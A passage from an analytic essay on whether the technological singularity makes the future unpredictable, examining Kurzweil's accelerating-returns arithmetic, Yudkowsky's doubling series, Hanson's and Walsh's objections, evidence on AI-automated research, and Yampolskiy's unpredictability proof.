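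His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil gives a much slower figure for technical progress as a whole, whose rate he thinks doubles about every ten years. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, where a "year of progress" means the amount that people achieved in a year at the rate of 2000. The figure comes out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade closes at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times:

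10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

This sum treats each decade as if it had run at its final speed from the first day. If the rate instead grows continuously, doubling every ten years, the total is the area under the curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800

The first of the two methods matches the other figures in *The Six Epochs*. Kurzweil writes that progress in the twentieth century was equivalent to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the next hundred years of progress will take 25 calendar years.

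| Method | 20th century | 21st century | Calendar years after 2000 to achieve 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20 | 20,460 | 25 |
| Continuous growth | 14 | 14,800 | 30 |

The twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth under either method, because a century contains ten doublings. The assumed doubling time therefore matters much more than the choice of method. If the rate doubled every fifteen years instead of every ten, continuous growth would give about 2,200 years of progress this century rather than 14,800.

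The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that the reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil had written that people would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in only seven. Bess asks what happens if the halving continues. Periods of 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. This is a problem with Kurzweil's illustration, not his rule. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years. These periods keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

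A more serious problem is that nobody knows what a year of progress is. Kurzweil charts the intervals between milestones such as writing, printing and the personal computer. To show that the pattern does not depend on his own choices, he combines fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and finds the same acceleration. The lists date the events but don't measure how much progress each one brought, so they cannot show whether the printing press was more or less progress than the computer. Their compilers may also include more events from recent times simply because they know more about them.

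In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) says that these charts show only that there has been acceleration. He was answering the writer Kevin Kelly, who had cited an attempt to extend the line on one of them into the future. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart uses a logarithmic scale for time. He thought a forecaster might be able to extend a different chart, which plots the time an invention takes to spread against ordinary calendar time. Adoption times can at least be measured. The World Wide Web, for example, reached a quarter of the population of advanced countries within about a decade. But an invention can spread quickly and change little, so faster adoption is not the same as greater progress.

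The unit also leaves out cultural changes, such as the songs people wrote, the laws they changed and the churches they founded in 2000. Even if technology advances by 20,000 of Kurzweil's years this century, music and religion may not change as much as they otherwise would have in 20,000 years.

### What Kurzweil says about prediction

Kurzweil thinks the future usually surprises people because they extrapolate badly. He tells a story about a man who owns a lake where lily pads double in number every few days. The man goes on vacation when they cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and he returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Kurzweil writes that exponential growth is unexpected only to someone who does not follow its trajectory. The lake's owner could have predicted the outcome with simple arithmetic, whereas Vinge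 thought that people could not foresee the world after the singularity however carefully they reasoned.

Kurzweil sometimes uses the language of the strong claim. In 2001 he called the singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" and wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control." But in the same essay he rejects the view that nobody can look past the event horizon. He recalls that in the 1980s he found it difficult to see beyond the arrival of superhuman machines, but after thinking about the subject for twenty years, he believed that people could understand it.

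By 2005 Kurzweil had qualified his claim of a rupture. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that the changes "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history" to unenhanced people. Mathematically, he says, there is no rupture, because growth stays finite and continuous. He has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon.

Kurzweil treats the metaphor most fully in the closing pages of the same book, *Epilogue* (2005). He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second and that civilization in 2099 will perform 10⁶⁰. He asks how people with such brains could imagine what that civilization will think and do. He answers that physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and that human thought is likewise powerful enough for "meaningful insights" into the singularity. He adds that black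 holes give off a faint glow, Hawking radiation, which may carry information about what is inside.

The comparison with physicists is reasonable only up to a point. Physicists can apply well-tested equations to places they cannot see, but Kurzweil has no comparable theory of society. History also has no equivalent of Hawking radiation, since no signal from 2099 reaches people now.

In an essay reprinted in *celebrating*, a selection for the fifteenth anniversary of his book, Kurzweil (2020) gives a different reason to expect surprises: the future will be more remarkable than any one person can imagine, because thousands or millions of people will be using their own imaginations to create it. This is a plausible reason for caution about predicting culture, which large numbers of people make together. But it does not depend on AI, and it would have applied equally to someone trying to foresee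 the novels or fashions of the nineteenth century.

Kurzweil moves somewhat closer to Vinge in his 2024 book. He explains that he chose the metaphor because people cannot comprehend such a radical change with their "current level of intelligence." He also concedes, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity." But he expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens.

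That expectation resembles Lorrey's picture of a receding horizon. Like Hanson's reply to Vinge, it concerns understanding rather than foresight, since people have to forecast with the minds they have now. Even if Kurzweil is right that enhanced people will keep up, the world of 2060 could still be unforeseeable in 2026.

Many readers nevertheless attribute the strong claim to Kurzweil. In the opening lines of their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, reproduced in *The Singularity and the economy* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote that Vinge and Kurzweil both "believe it is impossible to predict how the human future might unfold" after the singularity. Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, in a version archived in 2014, stated that both men argue such prediction is "difficult or impossible." That wording is accurate only if "difficult"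 describes Kurzweil's view and "impossible" describes Vinge's.

Kurzweil did not hold the strong claim in 2001, 2005 or 2006, when he explicitly denied that seeing past the horizon was impossible. The 2024 sentence about confidence is a version of the weak claim, since someone can lack confidence about the future and still know something useful about it. Vinge is the appropriate authority to cite for the strong claim.

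### Whether a rupture can have a date

Kurzweil expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. By 2045, he thinks people will have expanded their minds millions of times over. In his account, people would live with human-level AI for sixteen years before the break, whereas the popular claim places the break at human-level AI itself.

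AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached 2045 in the earlier book. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the early 2030s, he estimated, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and people would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy that much, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

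Kurzweil judged the expansion of the early 2030s too small to count as a singularity and the later one large enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why the first would not already transform the world. So the date depends on how much computing he judges to be enough, which the calculation cannot determine. The calculation also assumes that differences in computing power indicate differences in ability, which they do only with suitable software.

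Kurzweil can consistently give a date for the singularity without knowing its consequences, just as people know the date of an election years ahead without knowing who will win. His claims that the change is smooth and that it will look like a rupture are also consistent, because the first is about growth rates and the second is about how unenhanced people will experience the change.

Kurzweil's predictions are harder to support when they describe life after the singularity. He predicts that most experience will shift to virtual reality, where a person's romantic partner could choose a different body for them. He also expects civilization to remain human in spirit and machines to look after unenhanced people as "devoted servants." The first prediction at least starts from a technical trend, since cheaper computing makes better virtual worlds possible. The others are about values, which can't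 be inferred from the growth of computing power.

Kurzweil partly addresses this in an imaginary conversation at the end of *The Six Epochs*. Molly, a woman from 2004, worries that machines will want to use the matter in her body and surroundings for something more efficient. Kurzweil replies that the whole biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so machines would give up very little by preserving it. George, a machine from 2048, assures her that machines feel "reverence" for their biological heritage. Kurzweil's argument is a good one, but it shows only that machines could preserve the biosphere with little sacrifice. His support for the claim that they would want to is a statement by George, a fictional character.

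### Allen's objection and the comparison with a gas

Allen and Greaves mainly disputed the date. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, that the singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming."

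In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only the 2001 essay. In the book, Kurzweil had accepted that hardware alone was not enough and argued that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI has since advanced without needing neuroscience to advance first. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits better algorithms and very large datasets for systems such as GPT-4, so Allen and Greaves's emphasis on the brain now looks much less important than it did in 2011.

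Kurzweil's reply to Allen also contains his best defense of forecasting. He compares technology to a gas, in which each molecule follows an unpredictable path but the pressure and temperature of the whole obey simple laws. Similarly, he argues, nobody can predict which research project will succeed or which company will fail, but the overall price and performance of computing follow a smooth curve.

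This comparison shows that unpredictable parts can produce a predictable total, which refutes the most general form of the strong claim. Kurzweil also has some evidence that technology behaves this way. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that internet adoption grew smoothly through the boom and crash in internet companies' share prices around 2000.

The comparison is weaker as an explanation. A gas behaves regularly as a whole because the random movements of its enormous number of molecules mostly cancel out. Technology companies are far fewer, and they watch and copy one another. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, suggested that the steady shrinking of transistors reflected "a set of industry expectations and goals." If he was right, the curve stayed smooth partly because companies planned it that way, and it could bend if they changed their plans. Kurzweil answers that computing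 was already improving exponentially decades before the chip industry existed. That is a strong reply to Isaac, but it doesn't explain what keeps the trend going.

Small errors in the growth rate also produce large errors in the forecast over time. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book appeared. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or about one every sixteen months. The trend was still exponential, as he had said, but eighteen annual doublings would have given a factor of about 262,000, more than twenty times the reported increase.

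### From computing to culture

If the totals for computing are as regular as Kurzweil believes, a forecaster can use them to estimate roughly what machines will be able to do and what it will cost. Those estimates rule out some futures and show that others will be affordable. Someone who knew in 1990 how cheap computing would be in 2020 could have worked out that ordinary people might carry video cameras and large libraries in their pockets, but not that they would use these devices to find spouses or argue with strangers about politics.

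One of Kurzweil's own examples illustrates the difficulty. In his reply to Kelly, he points out that when an early computer network grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, it grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same amount of time and transformed society. He uses the example to show how explosive exponential growth becomes. But the two stretches of the curve have the same shape, so their different effects must come from facts about the people using the network. The owner of the lake can likewise use the doubling time to work out when the lily pads will cover the water, but he needs to know something about fish to predict that they will die.

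In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that the law of accelerating returns is driving exponential improvement in many measures of human well-being. If so, forecasts of computing would support some forecasts about society. But measures such as literacy rates cannot grow exponentially for long, because they cannot exceed 100 percent. And two countries with the same literacy rate and life expectancy can differ completely in what their people read and whom they worship.

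His predictions about culture therefore need some other support, which he usually finds in human nature. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that what will remain human after the merger is the wish to extend our "physical and mental reach beyond current limitations." He infers from this constant wish that people will accept machine additions to their brains, live much longer and spread through the universe. Forecasters often assume that people's basic wants will stay the same, and over a few decades they are usually right. But Kurzweil also expects enhanced people to redesign their own thinking. If they can do that, they may be able to change what they want, which would make his assumption least reliable in the period he most wants to describe.

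## Whether human-level AI is a sharp threshold

The full claim requires a point before which forecasting works and after which it fails. Kurzweil's curves have no such point, since he says growth stays finite and continuous. Other writers have described growth that reaches infinity on a definite date, and readers often confuse the two kinds of growth.

### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

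Suppose that some quantity x, such as the speed of computers, grows at a rate proportional to its present size. If x₀ is the starting value and k is a constant, then:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀·e^(kt)

This is exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Graphs of it appear to have a "knee," where a nearly flat line turns sharply upward, but the knee isn't a threshold in the growth itself, because its position depends on where the graph ends. An exponential curve always reaches a tenth of its final height about 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge of the graph. With a doubling time of ten years, the same growth seems to take off around 2017 on a graph that stops at 2050 and around 2117 on one that stops at 2150.

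The case φ = 2 of Sandberg's equation, by contrast, becomes infinite at a finite date. In the same notation:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

The date is t = 1/(k·x₀), and this pattern is called hyperbolic growth. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.02 per year, x initially grows at 2 percent a year. It reaches 2 after 25 years, 4 after another 12.5 and 8 after another 6.25, and the formula breaks down at 50 years. If x instead grew exponentially from 1 at a constant 2 percent a year, it would reach only about 2.7 by then.

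In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. He adds that the shape of the curve depends on how people measure intelligence. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right.

Data on AI progress don't settle whether human-level AI is a sharp threshold either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic one, to four measures of AI ability and finds that progress sped up on three of them. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several upward-bending curves fit individual measures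 nearly as well. The speed-up seems to have come with reasoning models in 2024, and nothing in the data ties it to machines reaching human level.

### Yudkowsky's series

The best-known argument for infinite growth on a definite date is one that Yudkowsky published in 1996. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it in a compact form. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Suppose that machines equal to those people take over. After two years, the machines run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three:

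2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Speed therefore becomes infinite four years after machines equal human researchers. After ten doublings, the machines would be running 1,024 times as fast as at the start, with about a day and a half left before their speed became infinite. In this story, human-level AI is a true threshold because that is when the researchers begin to speed up along with the computers.

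When Hanson criticized the series in September 1998, Yudkowsky replied, in the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, that he had intended it as an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it." He did not mean it as a forecast, and wrote that nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that machines would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still thought the series too pessimistic in one respect, because it makes the researchers faster but no cleverer.

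Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he doesn't think this matters much in practice. He argues that present computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would come close enough to a true singularity.

A model that reaches infinity stops working there, which is all Vinge meant by "singularity," but a more complicated model may still be adequate for forecasting. Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's thirteen commenters, recalled that world population had followed a hyperbolic curve for a time. Anyone who extended the curve would have predicted an infinite number of people. Growth slowed instead, but demographers could still forecast population with better models, and by 1998, as Sandberg noted in the same discussion, most models showed it leveling off at around 11 billion.

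### Whether improvement gets harder

Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. For example, schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had made chip designers far more capable over several decades, but chips were not improving any faster, because the design problems had also grown harder.

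He also asked what the doubling time in Yudkowsky's series was supposed to depend on. If it depended on humanity's total thinking power, it should have shortened as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depended on the number of people designing computers, hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, which hardly anyone would expect.

The dispute depends on how the work required changes from one doubling of speed to the next. If each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before, machines that have just doubled their speed will need r/2 times as long for the next doubling as they needed for the last.

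| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same (r = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Ordinary exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Slower than exponential growth |

Yudkowsky's illustration sets r at 1. Hanson's examples are good evidence that r is greater than 1, but he needs it to be at least 2. The steady progress of chips shows only that the work required grew about as fast as the engineers' total effort, including the help they got from their tools. Unless that effort was doubling every two years, r was below 2, and machines whose effort did double would have made faster and faster progress.

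Walsh describes a harsher possibility, in which the gains in intelligence shrink. If the gains, rather than the waiting times, halve with each generation of machines, a system can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Greater speed would not get a machine past such a limit, though Walsh admits that nobody knows where the limit would be.

The table also treats thinking as the only thing that slows research down. Max More, another of the thirteen commenters, disagreed and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people and organizations. He added that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not managed to produce a higher level.

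More's argument about experiments is strong. His argument about cognitive scientists is weaker, because they cannot copy themselves or edit their own brains, whereas engineers can run as many copies of a program as they have computers for. Finney and colleagues include a similar reply from John Clark, who asked what would happen if progress took a billion small insights but the rate of finding them rose astronomically. Hanson answered that he would first need a reason to expect such a rise.

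Vinge invented a hypothetical law of diminishing returns, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law," under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponentially better computers would then yield only linear improvement in what they could do. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but he suggested how people might tell. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept designing large systems by deterministic engineering, but he thought a singularity was likely on its way if they turned to unpredictable methods more like biology. Today's neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit the second description fairly well.

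An investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, now provides some direct evidence as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. Anthropic withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

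The doubled pace is evidence against the prediction that self-improvement would stall early, but it is much less than an explosion, and it may have taken far more than twice the effort. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew elevenfold after May 2026. If Anthropic's use grew at anything like that rate, each additional agent added much less than the first ones did.

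### Machines that improve machines

Walsh's favorite objection is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. In 2016 he wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had transformed speech recognition even though the algorithms had never improved themselves. That example is out of date. Klainerman describes AlphaEvolve, which has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its own underlying language model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the results.

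Klainerman still denies that such systems come close to a self-sustaining process. He compares them with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components of a cell but have not been able to make those components sustain one another. Similarly, improving parts of an AI system under human direction differs from building one that keeps improving with only computers, power and data. He also asks what measure of error a machine could have minimized to discover calculus or the theory of evolution, and he expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas for the foreseeable future.

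A report published the next month partly supports him. According to Infobae, the OpenAI researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, said that every idea they considered central came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said that ideas had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead for long.

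Klainerman's distinction matters for the runaway growth in Yudkowsky's series, which requires machines to do all the work. It matters less for predicting the future, because research in which people still supply one idea in ten could change the world quickly enough to upset most forecasts.

### Which milestone is the threshold

The popular claim puts the threshold at "human-level AI," but people use that phrase for several different events, and whether the future would become unpredictable is a separate question for each.

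The oldest candidate for the threshold is the Turing test. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarks that the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" and that daily life kept going. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring the public, but the observation is easy to check. People in 2026 still forecast elections, house prices and school enrollments much as they did before computers could hold a conversation. If passing the popular version of the test counts as reaching human-level AI, then it is false that human-level AI makes the future of human culture unpredictable.

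A second candidate is a machine that matches people in most kinds of intellectual work. Walsh finds it odd to treat this as a special point. People vary in intelligence, so he asks whether machines would have to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. He thinks the history of science, from Copernicus to Darwin, should make people doubt that the human level is special.

The uneven abilities of current systems make the question harder. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call the leading models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives examples. One of Google's models earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best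 model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1 percent right, compared with 90.1 percent for people. The best systems also scored below 20 percent at reproducing the results of astrophysics papers.

Models have improved since those tests, but their abilities are uneven, so there is no particular day on which machines become as intelligent as people. A strict definition will be met late, when the weakest ability reaches human level and the strongest is already far above it. In September 2026, as Klainerman recounts, as many as 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, yet few people would have said that those agents could do everything a person can. So if the future becomes unpredictable because machines outthink people, that could begin before anyone agrees that human-level AI has arrived.

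Believers in an intelligence explosion have a good answer to Walsh's question. The human level matters to them because humans currently do AI research, and the process changes once machines can do it. But this answer moves the threshold to a third milestone, the automation of AI research. That milestone is much narrower than human-level AI, since a machine could reach it without being able to read a clock or comfort a child.

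OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures the company's progress toward that milestone. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

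These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, which would explain some of the rise. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and noted that most of it comes from what companies choose to release. Even so, a doubling in seven months is hard to dismiss entirely, and the figures don't appear to show a single moment when AI crossed a threshold.

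The last candidate is superintelligence, which Vinge chose. It fits his argument best, since his reasoning concerns minds that people cannot model. But AI may also reach this level unevenly, becoming superhuman at mathematics years before it is superhuman at politics. Forecasters of culture have more reason to worry about superhuman political ability.

### Statements that people have already crossed it

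Musk and Altman both said in 2025 that people had reached the event horizon. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that things were so far "much less weird" than it seemed they should be. He noted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. He argued that people had crossed the event horizon because some systems were already smarter than people in many ways, and because the hardest scientific insights were behind him and his colleagues.

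Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media and took Altman to mean the point when AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman examines both statements and concludes that nobody has built a system that meets his threshold, which is the ability to improve itself autonomously.

Hutter had already suggested that the point of no return might come well before the first superintelligence, because governments find it hard to resist technology and market forces. He compared the situation to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but lacks the engines to do it. On this view, Altman could be right even if Klainerman is right about self-improvement. Hutter also noted that whether people have passed such a point depends partly on how much freedom one thinks they have to change course.

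None of these readings is about whether the future can be predicted. Altman follows his announcement by predicting that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, so he evidently does not think everything beyond the horizon is unpredictable.

People made similar announcements much earlier. Finney and colleagues preserve a 1998 post in which Yudkowsky declared, "We passed the point of no return in 1996." In the same exchange, Sullivan argued that companies and markets were already superhuman intelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought that one gentle version of the singularity had happened centuries earlier. If the definition is loose enough, people can date the crossing to almost any time.

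### A crossing that takes years

If machines pass people at one task after another over a decade or more, as in Vinge's soft takeoff, forecasters can correct their predictions along the way. This would remove the most dramatic part of the claim, that forecasting works up to a certain day and then stops working.

Gradual change would not make long-range forecasts reliable. Someone in 2026 who wants to know about marriage or religion in 2066 has to forecast every stage of the change in advance, without the corrections that later observers will be able to make. If a description of society has a 95 percent chance of staying accurate through each year, it has about a 13 percent chance of staying accurate for forty years. People throughout the period could therefore predict the next year quite well, even though people at the start could predict little about the period as a whole.

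If AI reaches human level gradually, our ability to predict the future can decline over decades and still leave long-range forecasts as unreliable as a sudden change would. A gradual transition weakens the case for treating human-level AI as a special boundary, because errors accumulate in the same way in any long forecast. Anyone defending that view has to argue that errors accumulate faster with AI than they did with earlier technologies.

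Gradual automation can also lead to an abrupt acceleration. Suppose that machines do a share s of all research instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast as before. Automating half of the work doubles the pace, 90 percent makes it ten times as fast and 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. Even if the share rises smoothly, most of the acceleration comes at the very end, when machines take over the last few tasks. Computers and experiments would still limit the pace, so it would not become infinite. METR (2026) notes in its review of a risk report by Anthropic that AI research could speed up substantially before machines fully automate it. Forecasters who expect trouble only after full automation would therefore expect it too late.

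Changes in research may also reach the rest of life slowly. Max More thought that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would be continuous, because it would have to act through existing companies, institutions and people. OpenAI likewise expects day-to-day life to feel "surprisingly constant," since the way people live has a lot of inertia. Both assume that people continue to run those institutions. Vinge's argument depends on who makes the decisions, and people could hand those over gradually too. A government might let an AI draft its laws, later let it choose among the drafts, and eventually stop reading them. Observers could follow each step, but after the last one, predicting the government's laws would require predicting the AI's choices.

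## What "unpredictable" can mean

Suppose a government hands its lawmaking to an AI. A forecaster might predict the wording of next year's tax law, whether the country will be richer in ten years, or what it will feel like to live there. They could fail at one of these and do well at another. Writers on the singularity use "unpredictable" for at least five different failures of prediction, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

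### Five kinds of failure

In the narrowest sense, "unpredictable" means that an observer cannot predict exact actions. A beginner playing a strong chess program cannot predict its tenth move but can be sure of losing.

Being unable to predict outcomes is a different problem. Transpolitica quotes Maxwell's example of a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside. A geologist may know everything about falling rocks and still be unable to predict which way this one will fall, because a push too small to measure will decide it. One event can also have both predictable and unpredictable results. Transpolitica gives the example of a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating and that people will discuss it in anguish online.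 It is hard to predict how legislators will respond.

A forecaster who is unsure of an outcome may still be able to give it a useful probability. Physicists can state very precisely the chance that a particular radioactive atom will decay within an hour, even though they can't say when it will decay. Nielsen made this point in the 1998 discussion using the 1996 US presidential election. Nobody was certain beforehand who would win, but the evidence justified giving Bill Clinton a very high chance of beating Bob Dole. For Nielsen, an event is predictable to some degree whenever people have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Prediction fails more deeply when people have no such grounds, or when they haven't thought of the possibility at all, as the villager of 1500 hadn't thought of the telephone.

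People can also be unable to imagine what an experience feels like. A zoologist can predict when bats will leave their roost and what they will hunt without knowing how it feels to find a moth by its echo. Bostrom's example was a universe that a superintelligence has filled with as much pleasure as possible. A forecaster might correctly predict such a universe without having any idea what the pleasure would feel like.

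Finally, a prediction can be impossible in principle or only infeasible in practice. Chess is a finite game, so a large enough computer could work out perfect play from the first move, but no computer that could be built would come close. Prediction is impossible in principle under Rice's theorem, from 1953, in the sense that no single method can correctly decide for every possible computer program whether it will show a particular behavior, such as producing a certain output. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites the theorem in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) as one of several results related to the subject.

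Rice's theorem gives the singularity claim less support than it seems to. It rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will behave in a certain way, but programmers can still decide this for many individual programs. The theorem also applied to the payroll programs of the 1950s as much as it will to a superintelligence, so the limit it sets won't change when machines reach human level.

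The strong claim requires that forecasters be unable to assign informative probabilities to any outcome that could matter to a decision today. If a forecaster had good reason to give one such outcome a 90 percent chance, the strong claim would be false, even if the forecaster could not predict any actions or imagine any experiences. The weak claim, to which Vinge retreated in 1998, requires only that probabilities become less informative than they were for past advances.

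The strong claim does not require prediction to be impossible in principle, since a practical barrier that nobody overcomes in time would leave people just as ignorant. Transpolitica's definition of the singularity includes outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee." But better methods or more effort sometimes overcome practical barriers, so anyone who relies on one has to explain why it will remain.

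### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tried to replace Vinge's intuition with a proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know its final goals. His proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
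2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The supposition has to be that a person can predict all the superintelligence's decisions, because someone who predicts only a few has not matched it. Disproving that supposition shows only that every person will miss at least one decision. A forecaster who got 999,999 decisions right out of a million would be consistent with the proof.

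Yampolskiy writes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, although he expects it to perform worst with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar areas. He also thinks people can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing its intermediate steps. His proof therefore concerns exact actions and leaves open whether people can predict outcomes or give them useful probabilities.

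Even for exact actions, the second step needs a qualification, because people often predict choices they could not have reached by their own reasoning. A patient who cannot read a scan may know a cautious surgeon well enough to be sure she will not operate. Such predictions work for single decisions but would fall far short of covering every decision, so they do not refute the proof. They do show that predicting a choice and being able to work it out are separate abilities.

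A more direct exception is that people can predict a machine's behavior by running a copy of it. A child who doesn't know how to play chess could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by running an identical copy on a fast enough computer. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, therefore says only that the builders of a superhuman chess program lose the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid." The exception is little help in forecasting a superintelligence's actions in 2026, because there is no superintelligence to copy yet.

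### What chess shows about predicting better players

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested whether the strongest chess programs predict ordinary players' moves very well, as they should if predicting a player mainly required being at least as good. The researchers sorted games played by people on the website Lichess into nine bands by the players' ratings, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. They measured how often various programs would have chosen the move that the person made.

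Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, matched the human move between 33 and 41 percent of the time. Leela, a program that had learned by playing against itself, never did better than 46 percent. The researchers also trained a family of programs called Maia on human games to choose the move a human would most likely play instead of the best one. Maia's best result was just over 52 percent. *Chessformer* (2026) reports 57.1 percent for the best program of this kind.

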